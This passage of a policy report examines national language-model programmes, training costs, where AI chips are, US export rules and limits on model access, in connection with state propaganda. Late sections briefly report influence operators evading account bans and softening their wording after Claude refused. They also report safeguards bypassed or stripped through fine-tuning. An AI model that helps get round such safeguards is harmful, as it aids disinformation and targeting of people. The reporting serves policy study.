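| Latin America: Latam-GPT, 2026 | About $550,000 | About 114,000 chip-hours (estimate) | 70 billion | Adapted from Meta's Llama 3.1 | Not known |

The sums in the second column are hard to compare because they cover different things, and India's is the clearest example. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) gives the IndiaAI Mission's budget as 10,372 crore rupees (roughly $1.1 billion). ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026), which reports a minister's answer to parliament, says the government has backed 20 proposals for models and approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects of all kinds. At $2 per chip-hour,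 that computing is worth about $19 million, less than 2% of the budget. The rest is for other parts of the mission, such as training people and opening AI laboratories.

Private investors provide most of the funding for Sarvam, India's best-known developer. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the government would receive shares in return for subsidised computing, in a funding round that valued the company at $1.5 billion. If the government pays the same price as other investors, a 1-2% stake implies a subsidy of $15 million to $30 million. Das's *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports* (2026) reports that Sarvam raised $345 million in 2026.

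The United Arab Emirates started early, releasing Falcon 180B through a government institute in Abu Dhabi in September 2023. Training took about 7 million chip-hours on a rented cloud, and for a short time the model was arguably the best that anyone could download. A state university in Abu Dhabi also built K2-V2, which was trained on about 12 trillion tokens. The final training run probably cost around $8 million. The developers report in *K2-V2* (2025) that the model outperforms Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, from September 2024, and comes close to Qwen3-235B, from April 2025.

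### South Korea's contest

South Korea has set the most ambitious target. In June 2025 the government launched a competition to build a model that performs at least 95% as well as the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The competition started with five teams, and the government required home-built models. In January 2026 it removed Naver, the company behind HyperCLOVA, because Naver's entry reused part of an Alibaba model.

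Four teams competed in the next round. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that they scored 47, 37, 35 and 31 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests of ability. A score of 47 would meet the 95% target only if the world's best model scored no more than 49, and the leading American models already scored well above that.

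The ministry then eliminated Motif, the startup with the score of 47. Benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points, and experts and users had found Motif's model less practical than the others. *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026), a Korean report of the ministry's briefing, adds that only four points separated first and last place on the benchmarks. The model with the best raw ability did not win, evidently because the ministry cares about what Korean companies and public offices will use.

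At the same briefing, officials valued the government's support for the three remaining teams at 40 billion won each (about $30 million) to rent chips for six months. They mentioned "about 1,000" chips but did not make clear whether this was the number per team or the total. It was almost certainly the number per team, which works out at $6.80 per chip-hour. If the three teams shared 1,000 chips, the price would be over $20 per chip-hour, far above any normal rent.

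A second project will cost much more. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won to build a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open-weight ones. The investment is twice what Russia budgeted for all its state media in 2026. It includes 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, or about $290,000 per chip. A chip alone costs far less, so the sum presumably also covers buildings, networks and years of running costs. The older competition continues for now, and *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that it should produce two finalists in February 2027, a month before the larger project starts.

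### Switzerland builds from scratch

Apertus is the best-documented national model, because its developers published the training text, the code and a long account of what went wrong. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre built it in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained both on 15 trillion tokens from more than 1,800 languages, with about 40% of the text in languages other than English (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025).

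The centre already had a supercomputer with 10,752 suitable chips, and the larger model used between 2,048 and 4,096 of them over several months. In early runs, a fault in the chips' driver software slowed some processors unpredictably, the storage system could not deliver text fast enough, and a bug in the operating system crashed whole machines. Something failed every few hours, so the team saved its progress every 250 training steps. It also had to write its own fixes for several of these problems, with the hardware suppliers' help.

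Hernández-Cano and colleagues put the main run at about 6 million chip-hours, not counting failures and slow starts. They estimate that a team with everything already working would need about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours, including normal interruptions. At $2 per chip-hour, the two estimates come to about $12 million and $18 million. The lower figure is close to what Project Lakhta spent in 2017 and equals 11 days of RT's budget. The chips used about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost $500,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. None of these figures include salaries for the paper's roughly 100 listed contributors.

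Switzerland trained Apertus 70B with about as much computing as Meta used for Llama 3.1 70B. Both models have 70 billion parameters and were trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Before being trained to follow instructions, they scored about the same on a group of general language tests, with 67.5 for Apertus and 67.3 for Llama. Apertus did worse on factual knowledge, averaging 58.9, compared with 66.7 for Llama and 72.5 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

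Apertus was behind even on questions about Switzerland. On the team's own test of Swiss regional knowledge, written in English and the four national languages, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 60.2 and the smaller one 62.1, compared with 68.6 for Llama and 72.7 for Qwen. A state that builds its own model to get better answers about the country may therefore not get them, at least on the first attempt.

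| Test, finished models | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School and university subjects (MMLU) | 69.6 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Mathematics and programming, average | 54.4 | 74.3 | 74.6 |
| Following instructions, several languages | 74.7 | 88.7 | 83.8 |
| Common sense, several languages | 55.3 | 53.8 | 51.5 |

Some of this gap resulted from the Swiss team's choices. The team excluded text from websites that had asked AI companies not to crawl them, and removed it even from older collections gathered before the owners objected. It also used a training method that makes the model less able to memorise passages. Both measures protect authors but may reduce what the model knows. The team also had not yet used reinforcement learning, which other developers rely on for mathematics and programming.

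Ibrahim reports in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026) that Apertus had more than four million downloads after a year but was still weak on key tasks. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, can work with images and sound, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5*.

### Singapore changes its base

Singapore also began by training models from scratch, but later stopped. AI Singapore, a government-funded research programme, trained the first SEA-LION models in 2023. The larger one had 7 billion parameters and took 22 days to train on 256 chips. That is about 135,000 chip-hours, or $270,000 at $2 per chip-hour. This was cheap for the field, but the model was trained on less than a trillion tokens, and Meta was about to release much better models for free.

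According to *SEA-LION* (2025), the team built later versions by further training a Llama model from Meta and a Gemma model from Google on text in 11 languages used in the region, including Burmese, Lao and Khmer. Adapting the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model probably took 10,800 chip-hours, about 8% of what the smaller model from 2023 had needed.

The team based the fourth version on a newer Gemma and then, in late 2025, on Alibaba's Qwen. *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on a rival method, reports that the Gemma version was trained on about 500 billion additional tokens and the Qwen version on about 100 billion. If the chips ran as efficiently as they did for Singapore's earlier 70-billion-parameter model, this training would have cost about $147,000 for the Gemma version and about $35,000 for the Qwen version.

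In September 2026 the team changed supplier again and adapted two of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) reports scores on the team's own set of regional tests, which covers seven Southeast Asian languages. The larger model's score rose from 49.30 to 63.44, while the smaller one's rose by only 5.5 points. These figures show improvement over Nvidia's original models, but they do not establish that the adapted models are better than the best Chinese open-weight model in a language such as Indonesian.

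Singapore has used models from four foreign companies in about three years. The team loses some of its earlier work with each change because it has to repeat the additional training on the new base, but this costs little relative to the budget. SEA-LION belongs to a wider programme that began in 2023 with 70 million Singapore dollars (about $52 million), and the computing for any one adaptation costs a fraction of a per cent of that. Most of the money must go elsewhere, including to people who collect and check text in languages that have little online.

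### Russia and Iran under sanctions

Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, is mostly owned by the state. The United States put the bank under full blocking sanctions in April 2022, and a year later it launched a chatbot, GigaChat. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper by the chatbot's developers, describes Russian-language models that, like DeepSeek-V3, use only some of their parameters for each token.

In November 2025 Sberbank released GigaChat 3 Ultra, a model with 702 billion parameters that anyone can download, and said it had trained the model from scratch. The design closely follows DeepSeek-V3, which came out 11 months earlier, and uses almost the same number of parameters for each token. If GigaChat was trained on as much text as DeepSeek-V3, the final run would have cost about $5 million at normal prices. Sanctions make chips more expensive and harder to get, but even at three times the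 price the run would cost about two weeks of RT's budget. Sberbank made a profit of about 1.6 trillion roubles in 2024, or more than $5 million every three hours.

Yandex built YaLM-100B entirely by itself in 2022. Three years later it still trained a small model from scratch, but it built its larger one, YandexGPT 5 Pro, by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, a free Chinese model that it considered a better starting point. Chip restrictions may encourage this approach, since they raise the price of training a model from scratch much more than the price of adapting one.

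Iran's programme is much harder to assess. The government presented a prototype of a national AI platform in March 2025 and said it would keep working if the country lost its connection to the global internet. In September 2026 the speaker of parliament sent the president a law on developing national AI, the state channel Al-Alam reported. In December the president spoke of AI as a way to raise productivity, according to Press TV's *Pezeshkian urges practical deployment of AI to boost productivity* (2026). None of these announcements included a size, a cost or a test result that outsiders could check.

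Iranian developers have adapted foreign models. Part AI, for example, made Dorna by training the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 further on Persian. The national platform may well contain similar models, and the government has an obvious reason to play down an American origin.

### Building compared with adapting

Apertus and Latam-GPT are unusually easy to compare on cost because both have 70 billion parameters. A Chilean research centre led Latam-GPT with partners across Latin America and spent about $550,000. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) describes the model as Llama 3.1 70B further trained on 300 billion tokens in Spanish, English and Portuguese, with much of the text from Latin American countries. The computing cost an estimated $228,000, scaled up from Singapore's chip-hours. Apertus was trained on 50 times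 as much text, and its training cost about 50 times as much.

Chile and its partners also started from a model that was ahead of Apertus on factual knowledge. But regional training does not guarantee a better regional model. The same paper found that PatagonIA, another model, specialised in Chilean Spanish, did no better on questions about Latin American culture than general models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which answered 81.5% of the Spanish questions correctly. The largest model from the French company Mistral answered 85.4% correctly.

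A shortage of data is another reason to adapt an existing model. A competitive model is now trained on 12 to 15 trillion tokens, and no Southeast Asian language has anything close to that. Even developers who train a model from scratch fill the gap with foreign text. More than half of Apertus's training text is English. K2-V2's largest source is 3.5 trillion words of English web pages, and its developers added about 950 billion words of questions and answers generated by a small Mistral model.

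Adapting also shortens the delay behind the leaders, because a team can switch whenever a better base appears. Those who build have to wait for their own next run:

- K2-V2 came out 15 months after the Alibaba model it beat and eight months after the one it approached.
- Apertus scored 69.6 on the test of school and university subjects in September 2025. Meta had reported 68.9 for Llama 2 in July 2023, which suggests a lag of two years on that test, though the two teams may have run it differently.
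- Latam-GPT had a base that was already 19 months old when it was released, so a slow adaptation can fall behind as well.

Governments that still build their own models do so for reasons other than test scores. Switzerland wanted a model that complied with European law and whose training text anyone could inspect, which is impossible with a base model whose maker keeps its data secret. South Korea wants companies that know how to train large models, which they would not learn by adapting a Chinese one. There is also some worry that, although a state can keep a model already on its computers, the maker may not release the next one.

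India shows how difficult it is for a company to sell only models it has trained itself. Dhruvaraj notes in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (2026) that Sarvam trains its models from scratch. In November 2026 it announced that it would also sell access to open-weight models from other developers, including Chinese ones. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions,Where is Its AI Industry?*, think it is fair to ask why a company with subsidised chips is doing this, but they mostly blame the government for supporting a few chosen firms and neglecting the industry around them. The same week, IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reported another state-backed family of models.

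Most of the reasons to build a language model from scratch do not apply to a propaganda agency. It does not care about authors' rights or the growth of a national industry, and adapting an existing model gives it just as much privacy.

### Political control over the answers

Governments can most cheaply influence what a model says during the last stages of training, when it learns how to respond to people. The Swiss team did this openly, publishing the charter of principles it wrote and used to guide its model's training on controversial topics.

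In Russia, the influence shows mainly in the questions that chatbots avoid. GigaChat's public chatbot answers many political questions with a stock phrase about changing the subject. This may come from a filter around the model, in which case a downloaded copy would not have it. China's 2023 rules go further and require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Chinese chatbots commonly refuse to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, for example.

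Political refusals are of little use to a troll farm, which needs a model that will argue. But they suggest that a government able to impose them could also ask developers for models that support its positions. This would require little training. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity used about 40,000 prompts on some 300 topics censored in China to train DeepSeek-R1 to answer political questions it had refused. The same technique could push a model towards a government's position, whether the government had built the model or downloaded it.

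A model adapted from another developer's base model can inherit that developer's political slant. Singapore, Yandex and the Emirati developers of K2-Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, have all started from the Chinese model Qwen. Their models may have inherited some of Qwen's habits on Chinese subjects, which the developers would have to test for and train away. A state that adapts an existing model therefore does not automatically get one that reflects its views, but correcting the model takes much less work than building a new one.

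### What the models are for

Most governments describe their programmes as language or industrial projects, and the designs fit those descriptions. Singapore focuses on Khmer and Burmese, South Korea lets ordinary users score the entries, and the Swiss model covers Romansh, which about 60,000 people speak. Some programmes are mainly about prestige. Pakistan's technology ministry said in its yearbook that it had developed its own language model, but Faisal, in *Pakistan Says It Has Built Its Own AI Model* (2026), found no name, size, list of languages or planned use.

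Other people can misuse a model built for peaceful purposes. Hernández-Cano and colleagues recognised that a model covering so many languages could help influence operations in places where no good model existed. They tested both versions by hand for this risk and found room for improvement, but nothing they thought should delay the release. They did not try to make the model resist users' attempts to trick it, because anyone with a copy can remove such protections through further training. An operator who wants to post in Burmese can download Singapore's work in the same way. These programmes may therefore do the most to lower the cost of propaganda in neglected languages, even though they have the least interest in producing it.

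The fact that a state has a national model is not evidence that it uses the model for propaganda. The Russian and Iranian operators that OpenAI and Anthropic exposed used American models, even though the Russians could have used GigaChat.

But those companies see only their own customers. Researchers could check whether anyone writes propaganda with GigaChat by downloading it and using it in the rewriting test that Icard and colleagues applied to CopyCop's articles.

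## Which states have the chips, people and data

To train a model like DeepSeek-V3, a government needs $5.6 million, about 2,000 advanced chips for two months, and engineers who know how to use them. The chips are harder to get than the money, because most countries have few of them and the United States restricts who may buy more.

### How long the same job takes

Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on the company's 2,048 chips. The same job would take 232 days on 500 chips and just under 12 days on 10,000.

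These times assume that doubling the number of chips halves the time. In practice, large clusters lose some speed because the chips have to exchange more data. A small cluster is slow, but it can still train a large model. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 11 terabytes for DeepSeek-V3, and 500 chips with 80 gigabytes each have 40 terabytes.

Having few chips is a bigger problem for the experiments before the final run. At MiniMax, research as a whole took about 4.4 times as much computing as the final runs. At that ratio, the whole project would take almost three years on 500 chips and about seven weeks on 10,000.

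The table applies this arithmetic to some known clusters. It converts their chips into Nvidia H100s, the usual unit for such comparisons. H100s calculate as fast as the H800s DeepSeek used. The last column uses Epoch AI's estimate of 246 million chip-hours for Grok 4.

| Cluster | Size in H100s | DeepSeek-V3's run | Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia: Yandex's Chervonenkis, 2021 | About 500 | 232 days | 56 years |
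| China: DeepSeek's cluster, 2024 | 2,048 | 57 days | 14 years |
| United Kingdom: Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 | 21 days | 5 years |
| China: chips reportedly bought by each of several internet companies | About 10,000 | 12 days | 2.8 years |
| Switzerland: the supercomputer that trained Apertus | 10,752 | 11 days | 2.6 years |
| China: Huawei's Horinger data centre | At least 49,000 (estimate) | 2.4 days | 7 months |
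| United States: Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic | About 700,000 | 4 hours | 15 days |

The times for the two largest sites are theoretical, since nobody could divide DeepSeek-V3's training efficiently among so many chips. The Horinger figure is indirect. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the site at 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, and the figure is based on the assumption that Colossus 2 is at least as large as New Carlisle. The row for the internet companies comes from a Reuters report, as summarised in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026).

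Chervonenkis has 1,592 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. Training Sberbank's GigaChat 3 Ultra probably took about as much computing as DeepSeek-V3 took, so Russia must have more than Chervonenkis, but how much more is unknown.

### Counting the world's chips

No public register shows where AI chips are, so researchers estimate it in several ways. Epoch AI uses customs records, because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. It finds that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the data, gives the American share for the first half of 2026 as 78%. China has about 18% of the chips, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere.

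Smuggling distorts customs records. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing. Its range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and even the low end is 140 times the size of the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 alone. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, find more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s at 1.26 kilowatts per chip.

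Sales figures show who owns the chips. *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, by You, Somala and Edelman, describes a count of shipments from the main chip designers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides those shipments among buyers using company disclosures and analysts' estimates. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Ownership does not show who uses the chips, because most leading AI developers rent them.

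Epoch AI also lists individual clusters. In *GPU Clusters*, Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025) estimate that their list covers only 10–20% of world capacity. They round the details of Chinese systems and omit their names. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the list, found that the United States had about 75% of the listed capacity and China 15%. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures as a minimum. The American share is close to the one from customs records, which makes the list somewhat more credible despite its gaps.

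Satellite images and building permits reveal the largest AI data centers. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that in July 2026 Epoch AI knew of more than 60 that were open or under construction, and that three of the top 60 were in China. The sites together equal about 12 million H100 chips in computing power, or 27% of the world's AI computing, which implies a world total of roughly 44 million.

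A country's share of the world's AI computing is a poor guide to whether it could build a propaganda model, because the total is so large. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would be about 1/22,000 of the world's supply. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's share at only about 5%, but that is equivalent to more than two million H100s.

### Which countries host chips fit for training

Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, researchers at the University of Oxford, counted the places where public cloud companies offer AI chips for rent. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024) sorts countries into those whose clouds have chips suited to training models, those whose clouds have chips better suited to running them, and those whose clouds have neither.

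A 2025 study by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu also recorded which countries' companies own the data centres and supply the chips. Voronoi's summary of the results, *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, lists 33 countries that host AI chips in public clouds, 24 of them with chips fit for training. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* gives 32 host countries and reports that more than 150 countries have almost no such computing. American companies run 87 of the sites and designed over 95% of the chips.

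The Oxford method counts only chips in public clouds, so it would leave out the supercomputer that trained Apertus or an intelligence service's private cluster. A country missing from the list may still have enough chips to train a model.

### What renting changes

A country can also train a model on chips that it does not own or host, as the United Arab Emirates did with Falcon 180B. Hosting chips does not give the government use of them. Liu and Turobov (2026) make this point about the whole AI industry in *AI supply chain country report*. They link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the supply chain, but find only one on Swiss territory. For Vietnam, they find one position through its own companies and four on its territory.

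Lists of models by country are therefore a better guide to where developers are based than to where the chips are. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) assigns each model to its main developer's home country, even if the chips were elsewhere. It also has a low threshold, including any model trained with more than 10²³ calculations. That many calculations would take about 80,000 chip-hours at the efficiency assumed earlier for DeepSeek, or $160,000 at $2 an hour. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 33 times as many calculations.

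Renting chips is risky for a covert operator because the owner learns who is paying and how large the job is, and can end the contract. The owner may also be accountable to the American government.

### The American rules in late 2026

The United States can restrict AI chips worldwide because its companies design nearly all of them. The current rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the office in the Commerce Department that runs export controls, names "weaponized disinformation" among the dangers it aims to prevent. A seller now needs a licence in these cases:

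- **The chips are going to a restricted country.** Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the rule restores licences for countries in three groups, which the United States lists over national security, missile technology or an arms embargo. They include China, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela, and also Saudi Arabia and Qatar.
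- **The chips might be passed on.** The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of smuggling. Companies with American parents are exempt there if the seller reports the sale.
- **The buyer belongs to a company from an arms-embargoed country or Macau.** This applies wherever in the world the chips are going.
- **The chips are for a data centre that rents a lot of computing to such companies.** This is the main change. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another law firm's summary, notes that the bureau had said since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export.

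India, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates are not in the restricted groups listed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, so buyers there need a licence only if the chips would serve companies from embargoed countries. The new rule also formally ends the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced. That rule would have required licences worldwide and controlled the export of some models' files.

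The limit on renting computing power does little to stop a Russian or Chinese company from getting enough to adapt a model, although other sanctions may. It applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's top speed in trillions of calculations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s at one data centre or a group of linked ones. With that many chips, DeepSeek-V3's final training run would take five months, and Singapore's $152,000 adaptation of a 70-billion-parameter model would take just over four days.

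Data centres that already rent out more than this to companies from embargoed countries have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose posts for a social media feed.

Some buyers that need an American licence do get one. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's then newest chips each to Humain, a Saudi state company, and G42, an Emirati company. If each chip is at least twice as fast as an H100, Humain could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in under two days. Chinese buyers face obstacles from Beijing as well as Washington. According to the Reuters report, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

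### People and text

Building a model takes far more skilled people than adapting one. Apertus had roughly 100 listed contributors, while one researcher fine-tuned the model that posted on 4chan. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that countries without AI computing also lose developers to countries that have it. Russia has lost many developers for other reasons. Its digital minister told parliament that about 100,000 technology workers, a tenth of the total, left in 2022. Russia still trained GigaChat 3 Ultra three years later. Gulf states can hire from abroad, so their small populations limit them less.

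A shortage of text in a state's own language affects its domestic propaganda more than its foreign propaganda. Russian makes up about 6% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, while Persian and Arabic each make up less than 1%. An Iranian agency writing for Iranians has to work with that small share of Persian text or add more from the state broadcaster's archives. To write for Americans, it needs English, which every good open-weight model already handles well.

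### Four groups of states

The table sorts states by the most demanding task they could probably do by the end of 2026. The third column marks states whose governments spend heavily on broadcasting or covert influence.

| Could probably | Examples | Large propaganda spenders | Least certain placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train near the frontier | United States, China | United States, China | China |
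| Train a capable model from scratch | South Korea, France, Switzerland, India, UAE, Russia, Israel, United Kingdom, Saudi Arabia | Russia, Israel, United Kingdom, Saudi Arabia | United Kingdom, Saudi Arabia |
| Adapt an open-weight model | Singapore, Chile, Türkiye, Iran, Qatar | Türkiye, Iran, Qatar | Iran, Qatar |
| Use only hosted services or contractors | Central African Republic, Tanzania, Venezuela | None of those covered here | Tanzania, Venezuela |

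Only the United States and China are in the top row, because their developers account for nearly all the computing that went into leading models, according to Poleg in *Old/New*. China's place is less secure because its best models are some months behind and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. In the United States, private companies own the models, so the government would need their cooperation.

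Most states in the second row have already trained a large model. The United Kingdom is there for its chips and researchers, not for Google DeepMind, its best-known laboratory, which belongs to an American company. Saudi Arabia's place depends on how many of the approved chips arrive and whether Humain can use them well. Russia's known machines are far too small for a training run like Grok 4's. South Korea could move up if it gets the 10,000 newest chips it plans to buy. But even if each were five times as fast as an H100, repeating Grok 4's run would take about seven months, and the leaders will have more advanced models by then.

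Iran could belong a row higher if its national platform contains a model it trained itself, but nothing it has published shows this. Qatar has trained a small Arabic model from scratch and built another on Google's Gemma. Its place reflects what it has done, though it could afford much more.

The boundary between the last two rows is the least clear, because any government could hire a few engineers and rent a server. States in the bottom row lack a known team more than they lack chips. They can also get AI-made content without a team of their own. In early 2023, Venezuelan state television showed clips with artificial news presenters made on Synthesia, a hosted service from a London company. In the Central African Republic, a Russian user of Claude supplied a radio station with scripts.

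## What limits on access have done

A government without engineers can rent a language model, or hire a firm that rents one, but it depends on the model's owner. Owners close accounts, refuse customers from some countries and hold back their strongest models. In 2026 the US government also began to decide who could use a finished model. Operators have got round account bans and country blocks many times, so it is more useful to measure how much effort and money this took.

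### Closing accounts

A company can ban only its own customers, and it must first find those who misuse its models. Anthropic itself found seven of the nine influence operations it acted against between December 2025 and August 2026. It learned of the Central African radio operation from a tip by All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the mercenary group, and of the operation in Kenya from a tip by OpenAI.

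The Bangladeshi operation is one of the few for which the cost of bans can be estimated, because Anthropic counted the accounts. One person used 29 accounts to generate at least 3,300 texts (300 stories, 1,500 headlines and 1,500 instructions for an image generator). If Anthropic had closed all 29, one after another, it would have closed one account for every 114 texts, a detection rate of 0.9%. Replacing them at Musser's average of $6.84 per account would have cost about $200. The real detection rate was probably lower, since the operator also used extra accounts to get past usage limits.

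CSET thought a rate of about 1% might push propagandists towards open-weight models, but this propagandist kept using Claude. Anthropic expects further attempts to open accounts.

Stop News, the Russian operation with the 172 followers, also came back. OpenAI first wrote about it in October 2024, and OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes another round of bans a year later. OpenAI reports that more operators now use several companies' models, so a ban by one company removes only one of their tools.

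A hosted model can also refuse individual requests. In the Central African Republic, a user asked Claude to name real people as militants in order to provoke action against them. Claude refused, and the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. A Turkish company that ran about 1,000 fake accounts aimed at Malaysia met several refusals and continued by softening its wording. The refusals kept some of the worst material out of Claude's output, but neither operator stopped because of them.

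### Blocking countries and checking identities

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran. In principle the block applies to everyone in those countries, whatever their budget, but staff at three Iranian state propaganda institutions had accounts. Anthropic can now require users to prove their identity when an account seems to be operating from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. It has not said how many users fail, so outsiders cannot judge how well the check works.

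A block can even fail without any effort by the user. Anthropic found that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and shown the customers Claude's answers. One of these customers, who probably worked for the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance records on one person. DeepSeek did the same with some of its customers' requests, including requests from someone who handled data for an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry.

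An American company could read what these people wrote, though they believed they were using Chinese models. A propagandist who rents a Chinese model for secrecy takes the same risk, but can avoid it by running a downloaded copy.

### Holding a model back

The risk of propaganda was once a leading reason to withhold a language model. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, partly because people might use it to write fake news. That August, two American graduate students published a copy they had trained with about $50,000 of computing, which is what RT spends in 70 minutes. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Withholding the largest version gave researchers time to study the smaller ones, but it could not have kept a similar model from a government for long.

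By 2026 the main worry was hacking. Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 went on general sale with strict safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil the restricted Mythos models. Withholding a model keeps it from rich and poor operators alike unless someone steals the files, but the company gives up most of the model's sales.

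Strict safeguards on a public model can have some effect too. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Chinese company Z.ai tried to extract Fable's hacking skills and gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. They then turned to an older Claude model and to one from another American company, which they thought had weaker protection. Losing the best model matters much less to a troll farm than to someone who wants to copy its most advanced skills, since the second-best model also writes good comments.

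### The June order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a government directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The Commerce Department was requiring an export licence for any foreign user (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

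The letter did not explain the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find flaws in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including one of Moonshot's, could find the same flaws. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon method more than 99% of the time but also rejects more harmless requests. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, ending a 19-day suspension. Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the danger.

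The legal basis is shaky. American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. But according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, a model's future answers do not exist yet, and the Commerce Department has said that potential access alone does not count as an export. A Biden-era rule would have put model files on the list of controlled goods, but the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025.

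The order made almost no difference to propaganda. None of the nine influence operations had used Fable or Mythos, and the Claude models they did use stayed on sale throughout. The order did show that the US government can make a company shut down a hosted model worldwide within hours, which nobody can do to a model that people have already downloaded.

### Government access before release

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and security. According to the law firm McDermott's summary, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order told three agencies to design secret tests of models' hacking ability and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". They also had to draw up a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to models up to 30 days before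 release. The order said that it did not authorise compulsory licensing.

The framework soon looked less voluntary. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. It got clearance for a general release on 8 July. OpenAI complied but did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026). *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the president, argues that the government's treatment of Anthropic serves as a threat to every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, whose politics are very different, also calls the result involuntary licensing.

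The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) notes that it was still unclear in October which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

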